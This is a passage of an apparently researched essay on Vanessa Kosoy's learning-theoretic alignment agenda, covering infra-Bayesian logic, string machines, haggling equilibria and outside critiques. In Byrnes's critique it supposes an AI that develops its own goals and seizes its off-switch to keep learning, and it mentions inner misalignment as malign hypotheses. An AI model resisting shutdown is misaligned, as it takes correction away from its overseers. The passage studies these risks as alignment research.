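Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) opens with *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which motivates the theory partly through a thought experiment about Dutch books (sets of bets that are certain to lose money). The second part teaches ordinary reinforcement learning, including regret and traps. The third repeats the theory with credal sets, which Gelb uses instead of the more general infradistributions for simplicity. In October 2025 Kosoy still described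 the sequence as "not quite finished". Marcus Ogren wrote up Kosoy's repair of infra-Bayesian physicalism the same year.

Thomas Larsen had already posted a "distillation" of the subject in 2022, and in 2023 John Wentworth had posted the result of a contest to explain it in the language of game theory.

### The cancelled summer and the PIBBSS fellowship

In February 2025 Kosoy proposed her own mentorship programme in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*. It would offer two to four people a stipend from the end of May to the end of August, weekly calls with her, and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She wanted doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers but didn't insist on credentials. Each participant would choose a project from her list, and the typical project was to explain an existing idea from the agenda in more detail or more rigorously.

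Kosoy commented soon afterwards that interest had been "modest" and asked people who had decided not to apply to tell her why. One reader had put off deciding until after the learning theory course, because the timing made the course and the programme seem connected. Another, Vinayak Pathak, wanted to see the project list before spending time on an application, so Kosoy added examples. He is presumably the Pathak who co-wrote her 2026 paper on efficient algorithms for robust bandits. The programme never ran, because Kosoy couldn't find the money.

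Kosoy referred prospective applicants to the PIBBSS fellowship, a summer programme run by an organisation now called Principles of Intelligence. In January 2026 she announced that she would mentor there again that summer, and that exceptional fellows might get a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards, if it had the funds. The 2026 call listed five pieces of work by her MATS scholars as examples of suitable projects, the same number as the February 2025 call. The number of fellows she has mentored is unknown.

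### Can the work proceed in parallel?

Kosoy replied to Soares that the agenda has many problems and that different people can work on them at the same time. The projects she and others describe support the first claim, that there are many problems.

| Project | Researcher | Direction in the 2023 list | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian logic | MATS scholars | 1, compositional languages | Simple version works, full version doesn't |
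| String machines | Cataltepe, with Kosoy | 1 | Theorems on output size and running time |
| Compositional polytope-MDPs | MATS scholars | 1 | Unpublished draft in early 2025 |
| Haggling | Gabor | None; several agents | One side proved, the rest conjectured |
| Quantum mechanics in IBP | Szucs | 18, physicalism | Toy model published |
| Rewards for unobserved facts | Szucs | 16 | In progress in early 2025 |

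People could work on each of these projects without waiting for another to finish, and newcomers made real progress on some of them within months. But three of the six have the same goal, a language for hypotheses. Trying several candidates at once improves the chance that one will succeed, but the results don't necessarily build on each other.

The work also depended heavily on Kosoy. Logic, string machines and haggling all began with her ideas or drafts, and her 2025 programme would have continued this pattern. Supervision takes time from the mentor's own research. In the survey by Rocket and colleagues, 95 per cent of mentors said that another scholar would have slowed their own projects. Only one or two people were able to supervise, so they could not have taken on dozens of beginners even if the agenda had dozens of open problems.

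Few people stayed. Szucs is the only scholar known to have taken a long-term position, and he is not listed on the team in Kosoy's later application for CORAL. Cataltepe and Gabor may have continued privately. Kosoy's review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* again described a shortage of researchers. A few weeks later, she had neither enough applicants nor enough money for a programme that would have trained at most four people.

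### A logic of partial knowledge

In infra-Bayesian logic, a statement corresponds to a convex set of distributions. "And" gives the intersection of two sets. "Or" gives everything in either set plus all mixtures of the two, so a short sentence like "the chance is 0.9 or the chance is 1" expresses the whole interval from 0.9 to 1.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* uses this to describe environments that an agent only partly knows. Suppose a hidden switch has two positions and moves from one to the other in each round with a probability between 0.9 and 1. An agent that knows the starting position but never sees the switch can be at least 90 per cent sure of its position after one round. After ten rounds the guarantee falls to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. A theory of a few sentences in the logic can specify the switch. Giving each such theory $\ell$ bits long a prior weight of about $2^{-\ell}$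 produces an infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI, whose hypotheses may leave parts of the world unspecified.

The logic is weaker than ordinary logic. "The chance is 0.95, and it is 0.9 or 1" is consistent, because 0.95 lies between 0.9 and 1. In ordinary logic, it would imply "it is 0.95 and 0.9, or it is 0.95 and 1", which no distribution satisfies.

The scholars also wanted a higher-order version, which can make statements about statements. This requires "and" and several other operations to be continuous, so that a small change in a statement has only a small effect. "And" fails this requirement because "the object is at position 1" contradicts the same statement with any other number, even one as close as 1.001 or closer. The scholars tried several other mathematical settings, but none worked. They couldn't tell whether the difficulty was technical or a sign of something deeper.

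The first-order version works for finite sets and covers all their examples. Another way to build an infra-Bayesian AIXI is to take a program that consults an unspecified source of answers, called an oracle, and let the hypothesis contain every environment that some oracle would produce. Logic is therefore optional for this part of the agenda.

### Machines made of smaller machines

Cataltepe worked on string machines, another candidate for the language of hypotheses, with a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. *Time complexity for deterministic string machines* appeared as a forum post and as a paper by Cataltepe and Kosoy (2024). Known algorithms for learning automata take longer the more states an automaton has, and a simple rule can require very many states. For example, a deterministic automaton that checks whether the 20th digit from the end of a binary string is a 1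 needs about a million states, because it has to store the last 20 digits.

A string machine connects small devices called transducers in a diagram. Each transducer reads its primary input step by step, changes state as it goes, and produces an output. It can also have auxiliary inputs, which it copies into its output without examining them. The inputs and outputs may be ordinary strings or more general structures from category theory.

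The original framework had no natural limit on how fast the output could grow. If each transducer in a chain doubles its input, the text is about a million times longer after 20 of them, and the next transducer has to read all of it. Cataltepe's solution gives every piece of input and output a size, called its degree, and limits the size of what each state of a transducer can produce. The limit is a linear polynomial, so it also restricts how many copies of an auxiliary input can appear.

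Cataltepe proved that if a transducer's output has finitely many possible states, the output's size grows at most linearly with the size of the inputs. The same is true of the total amount that a fixed string machine has to read. He also gave a sufficient condition for this total to grow only polynomially as the number of parts in the machine increases. Roughly, the number of connections that multiply the text a transducer has to read may grow at most logarithmically with the number of parts. For example, a machine with 1,000 parts and ten doublings lengthens its text by a factor of about 1,000.

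This safeguard limits what string machines can do. A string machine with finitely many states can't recognise palindromes by comparing a string with its reverse, because it retains only a final state from each. A more powerful kind can build and run other string machines while it runs, but a short description of such a machine no longer implies a short running time.

Kosoy called the method "rather elegant". It addresses the time needed to run a hypothesis, but a frugal prior must also make learning and planning efficient, which the method does not yet address. Work on compositional polytope-MDPs has made more progress on planning. Kosoy's scholars had a draft on them by early 2025, and she hoped they would finish it that year.

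### Haggling

Gabor's project was about interacting agents, a case of nonrealizability because two equally complex agents can't both have exact models of each other. An earlier solution by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein gives all agents access to a "reflective oracle", but there are many such oracles and every agent has to use the same one. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave most of an opponent's behaviour unspecified, so the agents may not need to share a design.

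Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) expands a draft by Kosoy. Two or more players repeat a game indefinitely, and each sees the others' moves. Each player has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others will respond. A hypothesis has a finite number of states and specifies, for each state and each move by the player, which responses are possible. Its value is the long-run reward that the player could guarantee if it were true. Each player then follows the same procedure:

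1. Discard every hypothesis that the moves so far contradict.
2. Find the remaining hypotheses with the highest value and draw one of them at random, according to the prior.
3. Play the best policy for that hypothesis until some move contradicts it, and then return to the first step.

The list always includes the hypothesis that the other players may do anything. No move can rule this out, so a player always has at least one hypothesis left.

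The players also need a way to start cooperating at the same time, and Gabor uses password hypotheses for this. A password hypothesis is that once the player has made a certain sequence of moves, the opponent will cooperate for as long as the player does.

Suppose Alice and Bob each decide in every round whether to hunt a stag or a rabbit. Each gets 3 if they both hunt the stag. A player who hunts a rabbit gets 1 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0. The passwords are unbroken runs of rabbit hunts. A short run takes up little of a long horizon, so all of these hypotheses have a value of about 3. Alice first draws a run of two and Bob a run of one.

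| Round | Alice | Bob | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rabbit | Rabbit | Bob completes his run |
| 2 | Rabbit | Stag | Alice completes hers, but her move contradicts Bob's hypothesis |
| 3 | Stag | Rabbit | Bob starts a run of four, which contradicts Alice's hypothesis |
| 4 to 6 | Rabbit | Rabbit | Alice makes a run of three, and both finish together |
| 7 onwards | Stag | Stag | No move contradicts either hypothesis |

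Neither player's first hypothesis was true. The last two hypotheses are true only because Alice and Bob act on them at the same time. Gabor conjectures that if there are many passwords and their lengths vary enough, players will almost certainly reach such a moment before the passwords run out. The number of passwords grows exponentially with their length (there are about a million with 20 moves), while the number of ways two players can be out of step grows much more slowly.

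Players haggle when they want different outcomes, unlike in the stag hunt, where both want the same one. In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), each player's highest-value hypothesis is that the other will always cooperate. Both therefore defect, which proves both hypotheses wrong. They move on to slightly less ambitious hypotheses, such as one with a value of 4, in which the opponent always cooperates and the player defects every other time. These fail too, because no pair of strategies gives both players 4. If Alice and Bob lower their demands at about the same rate, they reach 3 together, and a pair of passwords can then start permanent cooperation.

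The terms depend on the players' priors. If Alice has somewhat more ambitious hypotheses than Bob, she lowers her demands more slowly, and they may settle on her defecting in one round out of four. She then averages 3.5 and Bob 2.25. If Bob has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than Alice, he may lower his demands until he reaches the hypothesis that anything can happen. He then defects forever to guarantee himself 1, and Alice also gets 1. Gabor conjectures that two-player games always end in one of these two ways. Either the outcome is close to Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse, or one player settles for what they can guarantee alone and the other does as well as they can in response.

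Gabor's result concerns a single player. If one of the player's hypotheses is true, the player's long-run reward approaches at least the value of that hypothesis. She has to assume that the player can always return to a hypothesis's starting state, which excludes an opponent who responds to one defection by defecting forever. The hypotheses also contain no probabilities, so an opponent who defects at random in a tenth of the rounds fits only the hypothesis that anything can happen. The nearest alternative hypothesis is that the opponent cooperates nine times and then defects once.

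With three players, the outcome can be worse for everyone on average. Suppose each player names another. If two name each other, they get 5 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, all three get 4. Everyone starts by demanding 5, and eventually two of them succeed. If each pair is equally likely, each player can expect about 3.3, less than the 4 they would get if no two paired up.

Kosoy nevertheless wrote in early 2025 that haggling seemed the most promising approach to several interacting agents, partly because it predicts much more than the standard theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. A repeated prisoner's dilemma between patient players has a vast number of these equilibria, including permanent defection, whereas the outcomes of haggling, which Kosoy calls haggling equilibria, are typically efficient when there are two players. Haggling equilibria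 also come from a general learning procedure that the players didn't design for the particular game, and the players can have different priors.

She also expects alignment to need a theory of this kind. An AI and its user are two agents, an AI that serves several people has to settle their disagreements, and an AI that is unsure who its user is may have to find a compromise between the possibilities. She sees two ways to complete the theory. Researchers could require agents to reach haggling equilibria and look for efficient algorithms that do, or they could show that any agent with good enough individual guarantees will reach them without that requirement.

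In a review of Gabor's post, Kosoy warned that she was hardly impartial, since the work was based on her own. She noted that earlier research on agents that adjust their aspirations contained similar ideas. The argument that learning leads to haggling equilibria was still too informal to be even a rigorous conjecture. She also didn't know whether games with more than two players always have an efficient haggling equilibrium.

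## How outside researchers judged the agenda

Jessica Taylor's objections in 2018 mostly concerned what counts as a good agent. Later critics could also assess infra-Bayesianism and Kosoy's alignment proposals, and many doubted that the theory would apply to the AI that companies actually build. Too few people have published detailed assessments to establish a consensus. Several of them, including Kosoy's husband and someone she had mentored, were close to the work and understood it better than most outsiders.

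### Steven Byrnes and the indirect argument for safety

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it works like the human brain, wrote *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* in 2021 and rated his confidence in it as low. He was an outsider to the agenda, though Kosoy answered his questions and added replies to the text. He later commented on a draft of her 2023 restatement of the agenda.

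Byrnes illustrates Kosoy's approach with her Hippocratic principle, which requires that, by the user's own expectations, an AI not make things worse than if the user had carried on alone. In her proposed algorithm, the user and the AI share one output channel, such as a keyboard. The user regularly estimates the chances of success and failure over the next hour, day or month. The AI learns what the user tends to do and which actions later make the user more optimistic.

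Suppose a user working alone has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. An AI that looked for the best possible plan might rate a disastrous one highest and be certain to carry it out. Kosoy's algorithm instead draws, say, five plans at random from its model of what the user might do, and carries out the one it rates highest. If the model is accurate, the chance that the five include a disastrous plan is at most 5 per cent, so the AI's risk is no higher, however badly it rates them. The proof also has to allow for a limited error in the model. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

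In the comments, Kosoy presented this as a step in a series of weaker and weaker assumptions. In DRL, the adviser could never enter a trap, whereas here the user may enter one but must estimate the danger accurately.

Byrnes came to think that starting from desiderata isn't so different from starting from algorithms, because anyone who proves that an algorithm has a useful property can call that property a desideratum. He was more troubled that the failures alignment researchers worry about would rarely appear in Kosoy's proofs. For example, a regret bound shows that an AI will score well on its objective, so if seizing its off-switch would lead to a bad score, the AI won't seize it. Byrnes couldn't find a flaw in this argument but suspected that it hid the hard part of the problem. Kosoy compared the argument to cryptography, where a proof of security covers every possible attack without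 listing them, and where finding the proof takes a lot of work.

Byrnes also doubted, more specifically, that anyone could prove a regret bound for an AI that invents concepts without first solving inner alignment, the problem of making an AI's own goals match its designers' objective. He argued that inventing concepts is like playing a video game, because each idea affects which ideas come next, and one learns only afterwards which were worth pursuing. An AI that helps to invent microscopes might need to notice that lenses are related to some abstract branch of geometry and decide to study it. It would have to set itself goals, make plans and learn which of its own thoughts are productive. Such an AI might end up with goals that differ from its designers' objective, and might then seize its off-switch just to go on learning.

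Kosoy replied that inner misalignment does appear in her framework, as malign hypotheses in the prior. She agreed that an agent has to learn what to think about, and said she was trying to formalise this with what she now calls metacognitive agents. She also denied that she had a particular class of algorithms in mind. In her view, any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes over long horizons for some natural prior. She thought this was true of deep learning too, although nobody could yet describe the prior.

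The comparison with cryptography is a good answer to the complaint that the argument is too easy, but it doesn't address Byrnes's prediction that the proof will require a theory of how goals form inside a learning system. A regret bound for metacognitive agents would be the best test of that prediction, but in early 2025 Kosoy said an in-depth analysis of these agents was still pending.

Byrnes preferred prediction markets to infra-Bayesianism for handling nonrealizability because he thinks the brain builds its model of the world in a similar way. Kosoy objected that such a market only makes forecasts, whereas an agent has to act. Appel and Kosoy later used a market to supply the estimates for an infra-Bayesian agent, which partly resolved the disagreement.

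Despite his doubts, Byrnes thought Kosoy should carry on and deserved more resources. He wrote that no one had a plan that was sure to work, so a low chance of success was no reason to stop.

### A former scholar's review

David Matolcsi, a mathematician, wrote a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism near the end of three and a half months as one of Kosoy's MATS scholars, and published it on 28 February 2023. He wrote that he was far from understanding the theory in full detail, and that according to Kosoy only three people in the world did. He supported her continuing the work but advised newcomers to spend some time on the underlying questions in their own way before reading the infra-Bayesian posts. He thought many mathematicians, including himself, had chosen the subject because it suited their skills rather than because they believed in it.

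Matolcsi's main technical complaint was that the theory had many definitions and very few results. He could find hardly any useful property that Kosoy and Appel had proved for infra-Bayesian agents and that AIXI lacked. He didn't find this surprising, since basically only two people had worked on hard problems for a few years. His verdict varied by problem:

| Problem with AIXI | Matolcsi's view of infra-Bayesianism in 2023 |
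|---|---|
| Computation and slow learning | Does not yet try to solve it |
| Traps | Needs a completely separate theory |
| Nonrealizability | An improvement, but of unclear size |
| Games between similar agents | Only the most preliminary results |
| Newcomb's problem and its relatives | Handles them well |

The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 resolve much of the complaint about nonrealizability, but the complaint about traps, which he considered AIXI's most serious shortcoming, still holds.

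A reader of the review disputed even the success with Newcomb's problem. The reader thought one might as well cross out the cases where Murphy makes false predictions by hand, instead of using the Nirvana trick to make Murphy avoid them, and that the theory only returned what its authors had put in. Kosoy answered that a more general version of the theory doesn't need the trick. She also thought the reader was missing the main point, which is learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner can find the best policy for the original Newcomb problem by playing it repeatedly, but it fails in some similar games, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds in all the pseudocausal ones.

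Kosoy was less troubled than the reader by the failure with a perfect predictor and a transparent box. To succeed there, an agent has to stick to its plan after seeing something its hypothesis rules out completely, but a learning agent has to discard a hypothesis that an observation contradicts. Kosoy therefore suggested that a fair decision problem should be pseudocausal, and suspected it could be proved that no learner can do better. The reader still expected more of a learning agent. They thought they disagreed with Kosoy too deeply about philosophy to study the theory in depth, but planned to finish reading a summary of it and look for recordings of her talks.

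After a correction from Marcus Ogren, Kosoy added that IBP behaves differently, and that an IBP agent would take only one box in a straightforward repeated version of the transparent-box game. It can fail in a stranger game, where the agent first presses one of two buttons and the predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. The IBP agent may then take both boxes because it regards a version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me", and therefore as unpredictable.

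Matolcsi found the questions behind IBP more interesting than the agenda's other questions, and more likely to matter for alignment. One of them is what happens to an AI's values when its picture of the world changes. An AI that cares about people might read a chemistry textbook and find only atoms in its new model. IBP avoids this problem by attaching value to computations, which stay the same when the description of matter becomes more detailed. Kosoy and Appel had built the theory mainly for other reasons, so Matolcsi took its ability to handle this problem as a sign that they might be on the right track.

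He also saw drawbacks. If only computations matter, an AI could run the moments of a person's life a thousand years apart, or even partly out of order, and lose nothing by its own standards. The hypotheses are also less simple than physicists would hope, because they must include beliefs about what programs output. Kosoy replied that every agent needs such beliefs. He struggled greatly to calculate even the simplest toy example. He ultimately considered IBP a failed framework because of the monotonicity principle, which *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* traces to infra-Bayesianism itself. He wrote before Kosoy proposed her repair, and he hoped that a version of IBP without this principle would appear within a year or two.

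Kosoy's repair wouldn't remove Matolcsi's objection to building an AI that maximises a person's inferred values. If such an AI concluded that random fluctuations will produce conscious minds long after the last stars have died, and that the welfare of those minds matters enormously, he would want it to report this and let people decide what to do. He doubted that any proof could cover every such surprise. Kosoy admitted that her informal answers to these cases might be entirely wrong, but thought that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to find out than more philosophical argument.

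### Surveys and forum reviews

The yearly "Shallow review" surveys of alignment research linked to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* in November 2023, in an edition covering "live agendas", and again in December 2024. The links show that the compilers knew of the programme, but not whether they thought it would succeed.

Users gave more direct opinions in LessWrong's annual review, where they reassess older posts. One reviewer, who had recommended *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* to colleagues in mathematics, called the agenda underrated and expected its standing to rise. This reviewer saw a promising connection between Kosoy's search for a language of hypotheses and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to studying neural networks. Another called the agenda "very promising" and wanted researchers to combine it with more mainstream work, such as methods for supervising AI that is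 more capable than its supervisors.

Ogren, who disclosed that he is married to Kosoy, argued that the agenda could help even if nobody completes it. It might reveal dangers other researchers have missed, as it did with Mu's attack, or supply parts they could use separately. He thought this much more likely than a provably aligned AI, though also much less valuable. Before PSI, he had thought the main value of Kosoy's research was in solving strange problems that seemed to be about an AI being stupid rather than misaligned. PSI convinced him that studying fundamental questions about agents could lead to new alignment proposals.

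### Ideal agents and deep learning

The most important disagreement is over whether a theory of ideal agents can tell us anything useful about systems built by deep learning. Kosoy argued to Petillo in 2023 that it can, starting from the limits of experiments. A trend measured on today's AI may not hold once a system crosses some threshold or developers change their algorithms. Trial and error also requires people to survive the failures they learn from, so it can't teach them how to prevent one that kills everyone.

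Kosoy compared AI research with climate science. Physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet, so scientists can predict conditions that nobody has yet observed. Without physics, they would have only a correlation between carbon dioxide and temperature, and people could keep arguing about its cause. Kosoy thinks AI research is in that position because it lacks a comparable theory. With one, researchers could tell whether a failure in a small experiment reflects a general problem, and they might even find that the danger is less than she fears. Algorithms are also mathematical objects, so theorists can study them without waiting for data.

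Kosoy described several ways her work could affect real systems. Someone might develop a theory of deep learning that fits together with her theory of agents, which would let researchers prove things about trained networks. In an earlier comment, she had said that a pretty good theory of deep learning was more likely than not within a decade. Alternatively, her theory might lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning. If neither happened, engineers could still design practical systems by analogy with simple ones that have proofs. Deep Q-learning is a precedent, since it adapts an older method that theorists understand well.

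Matolcsi accepted part of this argument. Perfect chess play is easy to define, and chess players and programs approximate it. One can prove that a perfect player never falls for the four-move checkmate that catches beginners, and rightly expect the same of Garry Kasparov. But Matolcsi thought it mattered how close an AI would be to the ideal when it first became dangerous. He imagined an AI about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined, but able to copy itself. Napoleon was roughly a rational agent, since he had goals and changed his mind when he saw new evidence. But Matolcsi argued that a better theory of rational agents wouldn't have helped the British generals predict Napoleon's movements, or his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful.

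Matolcsi expected the first dangerous AI to be a similar collection of messy heuristics, but more alien. He also doubted that anyone would replace deep learning in time with something easier to understand. *Against strong bayesianism* makes a broader argument of this kind. It accepts Bayesian statistics but denies that an ideal Bayesian reasoner is a useful guide to human reasoning or to advanced AI.

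Kosoy agreed that real agents would at best approximate infra-Bayesian ones, but guessed that studying the ideal would still give useful insights into real agents. Her reply to Byrnes is stronger. A regret bound is a requirement on how well a system performs, and a messy system can meet it as well as an elegant one. If Napoleon's teacher had been able to prove a limit on the harm he would do, it wouldn't have mattered how messy his mind was. But someone still has to prove that a particular trained network meets the requirement, and that takes a theory of deep learning that doesn't exist yet. Until it does, Matolcsi's objection seems to me the better guide to what the agenda can offer developers.

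Kosoy's case also depends on having enough time. In 2023 she expected that AI capable of causing human extinction was still several decades away. She observed at the time that language models weren't strongly superhuman except in the breadth of their knowledge. By late 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Proving theorems isn't the same as planning in the physical world, but her estimate now looks too long. A programme that begins with foundations is harder to defend if most of the work remains and dangerous AI may arrive soon.

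### Could AI finish the work?

The reviewer who called the agenda underrated suggested that automated researchers could get around this difficulty by solving the problems Kosoy has set out. Many alignment researchers hope to hand their work over to AI, but few have said what the AI should work on. Someone replied that work on the safety of idealised agents like AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research. Others asked which agendas the commenter meant, but the discussion contains no answer. Kosoy's *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (December 2023) lists delegating alignment research to AI as one possible strategy, alongside value learning.

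The reviewer's suggestion was speculative at the time, but AI has since contributed to the agenda. In the one known case, from October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak credited GPT 6 Astra with improving the regret bound of their bandit algorithm, though they had already defined the problem and written the notes it used.

The agenda is well suited to help from AI because much of its output consists of proofs, which people or computers can check even if the AI that wrote them can't be trusted. AI could therefore do a lot to relieve the shortage of researchers, especially on problems that are already precisely stated, such as finding an efficient algorithm for robust MDPs.

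Many of the agenda's central problems have no precise mathematical statement yet. For example, Kosoy once conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour nearly determines its utility function. A reader asked whether one could change the utility function somewhere the agent never goes, and Kosoy saw at once that this refuted the conjecture. If the utility is set to zero after an action that the agent never takes, its behaviour is still optimal. An AI could probably have found this counterexample in minutes. It is harder to decide which weaker conjecture would still let an AI learn what a person wants, and a proof checker can't check whether a definition captures what people care about. AI that can do this research can also help build more powerful AI, so even if the theory is finished sooner, it may also be needed sooner.
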